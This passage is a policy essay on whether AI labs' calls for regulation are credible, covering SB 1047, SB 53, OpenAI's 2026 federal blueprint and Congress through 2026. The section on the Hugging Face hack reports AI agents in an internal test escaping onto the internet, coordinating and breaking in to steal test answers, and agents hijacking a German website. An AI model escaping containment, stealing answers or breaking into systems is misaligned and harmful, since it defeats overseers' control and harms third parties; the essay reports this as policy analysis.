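### Vance and Sacks

Vice President JD Vance raised the accusation about motive at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent, as quoted in *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*. His argument depends on large companies having asked for safety rules, as Altman did.

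As a senator, Vance had sponsored a railway safety bill after the derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, and Welch told the May 2023 hearing that Vance had said then that regulation could do good. Since Vance did not oppose every safety rule, it is a little more believable that suspicion of large companies shaped his view of AI rules in particular. But Trump had revoked Biden's AI order three weeks before the speech, so Vance was defending a policy the administration had already adopted.

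David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, made a more specific charge in October 2025, writing on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

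Amodei also rejected the charge, and aligned himself with Vance in doing so (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman, an investor, had been an influential opponent of SB 1047, according to Astral Codex Ten, so even someone who had fought that bill could find the charge against Anthropic unfair.

Sacks attacked Anthropic within weeks of its victory on SB 53. Anthropic was the leading lab that had done most of what advocates hoped for in 2023, and he cited its influence on state laws rather than a gap between its speeches and its conduct. This is a problem for anyone who wants a lab's help, because a lab that keeps supporting regulation exposes itself to the accusation of regulatory capture. OpenAI weakened that accusation in 2024 by opposing a bill to regulate AI after calling for regulation in speeches.

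| Who and when | Main reasons | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren to Wiener, 7 August 2024 | Immature science, hypothetical risks, open source, California's economy | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August 2024 | Startups, liability, open source, China, limits on state power | Says costs would favour big tech, but alleges no motive |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August 2024 | Weak evidence, open source, federal authority, China | Yes, in one paragraph |
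| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 22 August 2024 | Premature rules, federal duplication, open source | No |
| Newsom, 29 September 2024 | Wrong test for risk, weak evidence, innovation | No |
| Vance, February 2025 | Industrial growth, and suspicion of incumbents | Yes |
| Sacks, October 2025 | Harm to startups from state laws | Yes, as the main charge |

The charge was marginal in California in 2024 and prominent in Washington in 2025. In between, a different set of people had taken office.

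### What distance would have changed

If advocates had kept away from the labs from the start, the Center for AI Safety would have published its statement with only scientists' names on it, and nobody outside the companies would have quoted Altman with approval. But Altman would still have testified, and Andreessen would still have written about bootleggers. Keeping away would not have protected the scientists from criticism either, since LeCun accused Hinton and Bengio of giving ammunition to lobbyists even though neither ran an AI company.

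Other causes of the lost support would also have remained, the largest probably being the 2024 election. In May 2023 senators from both parties spoke in favour of an AI agency, and Durbin, a Democrat, was pleased by how bipartisan the effort was. Vance and Sacks had power over AI policy in 2025 because Trump had won, and a different list of signatures on a one-sentence statement is unlikely to have affected the election.

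Competition with China was a reason for caution about regulation from the beginning. When Welch asked about the risks of a regulatory agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". At the same hearing, Blumenthal rejected a pause because adversaries were moving ahead. Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren and Eshoo all used the point against SB 1047. If anything, the labs' support for regulation weakened this objection for as long as that support lasted, because the companies competing with China were saying they could accept some rules.

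Industry could also outspend advocates regardless of what advocates said about Altman, and it had decades of political connections that they lacked. House members who complained about "hypothetical existential risks" were objecting to the message about extinction itself. Advocates believed that message and would have spread it without Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, just as the organisers of the pause letter went ahead without their signatures.

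Polls give little sign that the public held advocates' association with lab leaders against them. According to Astral Codex Ten, opponents of SB 1047 released a poll with a loaded question, and people from both sides then agreed on fairer wording. In the reworded poll, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25, with strong support from Democrats, Republicans and technology workers. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi cited another poll in which 77 per cent of likely California voters supported the bill, but his group had co-sponsored it, so the jointly worded poll is the better guide.

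Neither figure shows how people would have answered if the labs had stayed silent in 2023, and few respondents can have known who had signed what. Distrust of AI companies could also push opinion either way, since someone who distrusts OpenAI may want it regulated or may suspect any regulation it asks for. Still, advocates had public support in 2024 but did not get the governor's signature.

On this evidence, the left would probably have been more receptive to advocates, and perhaps a year or so earlier, if they had kept their distance from lab leaders. Actors' unions and socialist magazines came to support SB 1047 during the fight over it, and might have helped to shape it if they had trusted its sponsors from the beginning. This seems unlikely to have changed Newsom's mind, and very unlikely to have changed federal policy after the election.

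### Altman's words against OpenAI

Advocates also gained from the lab leaders' statements. The most common objection to SB 1047 was that nobody yet knew how to test models for catastrophic dangers. Gandhi answered the House Democrats by pointing out that many of the top labs had already agreed to such tests in the White House commitments. That is a good reply to anyone who says the tests are impossible, but a weaker one to Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that auditors had no agreed standard for judging the tests. It is weaker there because the companies had promised to run tests without accepting penalties for running them badly.

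Saunders and Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employees, used Altman's own words more aggressively. They reminded Newsom that Altman had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", had asked Congress to intervene, and had once said OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation". Then they asked what OpenAI's voluntary commitments were worth if it opposed SB 1047, which mostly repeated them. Without the 2023 statements, OpenAI could have fought the bill as any company fights a new regulatory burden, without having to explain why it wanted to wait for Congress.

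It is harder to show that the quotations won votes. Opposition in the state Senate grew from one vote in May to nine at the end of August, although Wiener had softened the bill in between. Embarrassing OpenAI did not prevent that increase, though the vote might have been closer without it.

Advocates did not need to be close to the labs to make this argument. Altman's testimony and the White House commitments were public, so a campaigner who had always distrusted him could have quoted them just as well. Marcus, who was never the labs' ally, did so when he wrote about OpenAI's reversal. Only the signatures on the extinction statement required the lab leaders' cooperation, and the most useful quotations in the fight over SB 1047 came from other sources.

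## When a lab leader's call for regulation can be relied on

An advocate who hears a chief executive ask for regulation wants to know what the company will do when a bill arrives. The opposite of cheap talk is a costly signal, meaning one that would be expensive for a company that planned to fight the rule. Five tests help to tell costly signals from cheap talk:

- Does the call name a bill?
- Does it cover the company's own current models?
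- Would it cost the company something it could otherwise avoid?
- Does it match the company's lobbying and its leaders' political spending?
- Has it survived a change in political conditions?

### Why the tests work, and where they fail

A bill has definitions, deadlines and penalties, so a company that endorses one can't later claim that it had some other law in mind. The company may also anger its investors and trade associations. General praise for regulation carries neither risk. But there isn't always a bill to endorse, and a company can safely endorse one that is bound to fail or has already passed. An endorsement is most reliable while legislators are still undecided.

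Coverage of current models matters because a rule that applies only to future systems doesn't reduce this year's revenue, and the company has time to weaken it before it takes effect. Many advocates worry mainly about future models, so the test should probably include the next model a company plans to release, but not a hypothetical system that may be ten years away.

Suppose a lab already spends $50 million a year on safety tests. A law requiring those tests would cost it almost nothing more, and may cost its rivals a good deal. Suppose another law lets an official delay a release by three months, and the model would have earned $500 million a month. The lab could lose $1.5 billion, so its support for the second law is much better evidence that its call for regulation can be relied on.

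However, the loss has to be multiplied by the chance that the law passes. If Congress has a 1 per cent chance of passing the second law, the expected loss is only $15 million, which a company might accept in return for good publicity. Even a law that copies a company's existing practice takes away its freedom to change that practice later, a freedom Anthropic used when it dropped its implied promise to pause alone.

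Lobbying and election spending help in judging whether a lab leader's call for regulation is sincere, because companies do much of their lobbying out of public view and spending millions of dollars on elections is deliberate. This evidence is still hard to interpret. An executive's donations are his own, not his company's, and he may give to a group for reasons that have little to do with safety laws. A donation in favour of regulation doesn't prove public spirit either, since it can also buy influence over what the regulation contains.

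In May 2023 senators from both parties welcomed an AI company's call for rules. Asking an administration that wants fewer rules is riskier, so a call is more believable if the company repeats it after a change of government. But this test takes years, and an advocate usually has to decide within weeks. It also penalises a company that changes its mind for a good reason, such as new evidence about the danger.

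### Altman in May 2023

Altman's call for licensing did badly on the tests an advocate could have applied at the time. He named no bill, though no licensing bill was before Congress. He told Hirono that the scheme would not apply to existing models. A licence that an agency could withdraw would have burdened OpenAI more than almost anything it has asked for since, but Congress was unlikely to create one soon.

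Within five weeks, TIME had published OpenAI's requests to narrow the European AI Act, so advocates could apply the lobbying test too. Only the political test required hindsight, and Altman eventually failed it clearly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, citing people familiar with his message, that by June 2026 Altman was in Washington urging Congress to reject proposals that would require government approval before a model's release. He wanted more money and scientists for government testing instead.

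### Anthropic and SB 53

SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, applies its main duties to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that these developers must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

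Wiener left out much of what the companies had fought over in 2024. The San Francisco news site Mission Local compared the two bills and noted that SB 53 does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before the legislature's final vote and three weeks before Newsom signed it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law, but it supported the state bill because it did not expect Washington to act in time. The endorsement was for a specific bill that covered Anthropic's own models, and it came while it could still affect the outcome.

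But SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which already did most of what the law asked for. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and foreign rules, found the same pattern in other states, where the most demanding proposals had failed and modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. Support for SB 53 is good evidence that a company will accept transparency, but weak evidence that it would accept a regulator able to stop it.

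Anthropic's later conduct is more informative. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, part of a political network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June it published a framework, with an essay by Amodei, that proposed testing AI models under a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. Such a decision could cost Anthropic a great deal, although the framework was not yet a bill.

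Anthropic also kept asking for rules under an administration that disliked them, and Sacks attacked it for doing so. Of the four cases, this comes closest to passing all five tests.

A sceptic can still explain Anthropic's support for regulation mostly by self-interest. Anthropic markets itself as the careful lab, so strict rules may hurt it less than its rivals, and $20 million is a modest sum to spend on gaining allies in Congress. But an advocate who only wants to know whether Anthropic will support a given bill does not need to know its motives. It is still unclear whether Anthropic would support an expensive law that was close to passing. It has supported a cheap law and proposed an expensive one, but no legislature has yet come close enough to passing an expensive one to test this.

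### OpenAI in 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate for the first time in two years, at a hearing about competition with China. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman noted that Altman had mentioned AI safety dozens of times in 2023 but that references to it were now absent. The senators' choice of subject explains some of the difference, but Altman did not raise his old proposal, though he could have.

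In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on the company's behalf. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not mention the bill by name. Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had either signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

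OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to testing with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the letter's terms, OpenAI would have complied with California's law more or less automatically. Lehane's argument about duplication was reasonable, since the European code covers much of the same ground and federal testers can use secret information that a state can't. But both arrangements were voluntary, and if OpenAI had broken its promises under either, California would have struggled to enforce its own law.

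The letter also compared state AI rules to regulations that might have hampered California's aerospace industry during the Space Race. In an accompanying post, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" drawn from about 1,000 bills then in state legislatures.

OpenAI and Fortune later gave different accounts of the company's position on SB 53. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53". Quiroz-Gutierrez, in Fortune, wrote that it had lobbied against the legislation. Timing explains most of the conflict, because OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In its earlier letter on the bill, OpenAI did not ask Newsom for a veto, but it did ask for a way round the bill's requirements, so "lobbied against"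 is a fair summary. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates the opposition to 2024, before SB 53 existed, and presumably means SB 1047.

Two weeks after the letter, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It planned to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. According to NOTUS, the network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported that he gave another $25 million to President Trump's super PAC.

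In June 2026 OpenAI distanced itself from this money, saying that it had given nothing to any super PAC or campaign and did not direct Leading the Future's activities. That may well be true, and a president's donations are weaker evidence than a company's. But Brockman is a co-founder who helps run OpenAI, and his spending in 2025 supported the same position as Altman's testimony and Lehane's letter. That year, an advocate could reliably have expected the company to resist state rules.

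### OpenAI's federal blueprint

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for a national law that was far more detailed than anything Altman had offered in 2023. Large developers would have to assess severe risks, protect their unreleased weights, report incidents involving released models and hire an outside auditor every year. Employees who raised concerns would have legal protection. Companies would face "enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules and would get no blanket protection from liability.

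The plan would also require the most capable models to go through government tests at CAISI before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise to run them. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. In return for the plan's requirements, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

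Khan went through the plan clause by clause and concluded that the evaluation was closer to advice than to a test a model must pass before release. A company that disagreed with CAISI could release its model anyway, as long as it published the findings and its response. A bad report would embarrass the company and could help someone sue it later, but neither the embarrassment nor the lawsuit would undo a catastrophe.

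The deadline makes this worse when CAISI is busy. If it can finish ten evaluations a year and the labs submit fifteen models, companies could start selling five of them without a completed review and without breaking any rule. Khan suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead of treating a missed deadline as permission.

She also worried about timing, because Congress could abolish state laws in a day but CAISI would need years to develop the tests and train the auditors. SB 53 is already in force, so an early override would remove working rules before their replacement was ready. Her third concern was that the labs would help CAISI write its methods, a form of the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared.

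OpenAI did depart from the administration on one point. It wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to run the evaluations, whereas the White House had put the National Security Agency in charge, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). But the blueprint and the president's voluntary order did not differ on whether the government could stop a release, the power that would have hurt OpenAI most.

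### OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack

In the summer of 2026, an incident involving its models gave OpenAI a reason to ask for more regulation. Agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. California officials told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's reporting rules mostly covered other kinds of harm and did not apply to incidents like this one during an evaluation.

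On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get round a lab's internal controls. The Next Web called OpenAI the first major lab to request changes to the law, but pointed out that the legislative session was in its final days. OpenAI endorsed four California bills the next month, but none was the amendment it had asked for.

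This request did better on the tests than anything OpenAI had said in 2023, because it named a law and covered models still in training. The cost to OpenAI is harder to judge, because it had already decided to pay for the new safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal duty would mainly have stopped OpenAI from dropping them and made its rivals pay for them too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could become a "moat" against newcomers, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. SB 53's revenue threshold limits that danger, at least for now.

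In the September post, Lehane went further and wrote that the United States needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and that Congress should act before it adjourned. He was particularly worried about AI systems speeding up the development of their own successors. The rules would apply to the few best-funded labs and would include testing, independent assessment, incident reports and monitoring for models that pursue goals against human intent. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but did not say who would enforce them.

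He endorsed four bills that California's legislature had already passed:

| Bill | What it does | What it asks of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks | Little directly |
| AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence | Little directly, since the duties fall on auditors |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by minors | Possibly a good deal, if its chatbots count |
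| AB 1864 | Requires makers of synthetic DNA and the machines that produce it to follow federal screening standards | Nothing |

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that week. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills and said it had reconsidered because models had recently become much more capable. That is a good reason to reconsider. But the endorsements came after the legislature had voted, when only the governor's signature was in doubt, and none of the bills would let anyone delay a frontier model.

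News reports made the post sound stricter than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's demands. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In the post, the phrase describes something OpenAI had introduced for one of its own models, Astra, before "broader internal deployment". OpenAI does not ask Congress there to require such a gate. This matters because a compulsory gate would contradict the June blueprint, under which the developer always decides whether to release.

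One of the September proposals might have hurt OpenAI. Lehane wanted companies to give prompt written notice to anyone whose systems their models broke into during development. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring, and that company officials kept quiet for weeks after finding out. A notice rule would probably have forced an earlier and embarrassing disclosure.

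Six days after the post, Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, including independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The June blueprint had already proposed yearly audits, but now OpenAI was supporting them in a bill that Congress could pass, though it remained free to oppose the bill as a whole.

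### The money in the 2026 elections

OpenAI's policy had changed, but Leading the Future was already spending Brockman's money. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress that year. Public First, the network that Anthropic had helped to fund, supported Bores, who lost in June. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on his race, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

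In September, Lehane listed the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported. OpenAI's president had therefore helped fund a campaign against the person who wrote a law that OpenAI said it supported. The Next Web thought the two positions were consistent if the question was which state rules to allow, not whether to allow any. That is possible, but an advocate would be unwise to base a plan on it.

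Brockman told OpenAI staff around the end of September that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). This removed some of the contradiction, but it isn't evidence that he had come to favour regulation, because a donation can distract a company whatever its president thinks of regulation.

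The table compares the four cases.

| Test | Altman, May 2023 | Anthropic, 2025–26 | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a bill | No, but there was none to name | Yes, before the final vote | No, even while SB 53 was pending | Four state bills after they passed, then parts of a federal one |
| Covers current models | No | Yes | Only through voluntary agreements | Yes, including models in training |
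| Avoidable cost | Large, but unlikely to happen | Small under SB 53, large under its 2026 proposal | Almost none | Mostly small, except for the duty to disclose break-ins |
| Matches lobbying and spending | No, given its requests in Europe | Yes | Yes, but against state rules | Only partly, because of Brockman's earlier donations |
| Survives political change | No | So far | No, compared with 2023 | Too early to know |

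OpenAI's 2026 position deserves more trust than Altman's testimony did, but less than Anthropic's record. The company's different behaviour in the past is not reason enough to dismiss it. But OpenAI has not returned to its 2023 position, since it now rejects the government veto that was central to Altman's original plan.

### How advocates and sceptics received the 2026 calls

Safety advocates welcomed OpenAI's June blueprint more than one might expect after SB 1047. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, called it "highly reasonable" in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He thought it could lead to a deal worth accepting, in which advocates would give up state laws on frontier risk in exchange for a strong federal one.

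He worried mostly about what would happen to the deal afterwards. Congress might weaken provisions that were already weak in the state laws. The administration might enforce them selectively or not at all. Congress might then decide it had dealt with the problem and never return to it, while the states could no longer act. He also thought fines of a million dollars were far too small. He was less troubled than Khan that CAISI could not block a release, because he expected the government to step in somehow if a test result was frightening enough.

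Dean Ball, another commentator whom Mowshowitz quoted, liked the blueprint for nearly the opposite reason. He thought civilian testing, mostly without secrecy, was the best way to keep the process from becoming licensing. People who want different things can evidently support the same document, which helps to pass a law but makes their support harder to interpret.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had worked for SB 1047, was wary of giving up state laws. In August he welcomed OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53. He thought it helped for policymakers to hear from OpenAI that a model could be dangerous before release, an idea still new to them. But he found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", according to The Next Web. He was also tired of OpenAI's term "reverse federalism", which seemed to him "kinda like normal federalism". OpenAI uses the term for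 letting states agree on rules that Congress later adopts.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He recalled that some of those now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

Others suspected a sales pitch. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Shah noted, so each had reasons to look both powerful and responsible. A Google DeepMind employee who spoke to Dixit took the break-ins more seriously, as a warning, but doubted that voluntary restraint would spread. The employee thought that only the leading labs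 were in a position to ease off and that xAI never would.

The Next Web returned to the argument about barriers to entry, writing that a well-resourced lab already did everything on OpenAI's September list. But Lehane had asked for an exemption for startups and for researchers far from the frontier. Discussing the blueprint, Khan had pointed out that a growing company would still face the cost when it reached the frontier.

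Wiener complained about lost time, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. A former OpenAI employee thought the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. It is doubtful that the hack met SB 1047's definition of critical harm, which required mass casualties or enormous damage. The outside audits are a stronger example. In 2026 the researchers who investigated OpenAI depended on its permission and agreed not to examine how well it had handled the incident. An auditor with a legal mandate would have had a better chance of examining that.

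### What Congress had done by December 2026

In early June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, added to the many proposals in Congress with a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

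Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July, with Trahan among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would override fewer state laws than the June draft, and some policy groups that had disliked that draft preferred it.

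Senate negotiators were drafting a stricter bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, though it too would have overridden state laws.

None of these became law. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress, and Trump still opposed regulation. Kennedy, who in 2023 had asked Altman for his ideal reforms, tried to pass a narrow bill requiring companies to have a "kill switch" that they themselves would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them.

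The elections improved the prospects for regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including in South Carolina, the networks' largest general-election bet. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. It is a rival network with an interest in that conclusion, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) also found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races had gone to losing candidates.

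Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought a federal standard was now possible, though Trump can still veto one. A Congress friendlier to regulation makes it easier for a lab to praise regulation in general, because doing so will please the people in charge. It also makes a strict bill more likely to pass, so a lab risks more by endorsing one. If a new bill brings back the Senate's power to block unsafe models, OpenAI will have to choose between its September call for Congress to act and its June insistence that no agency should decide whether a model is released.
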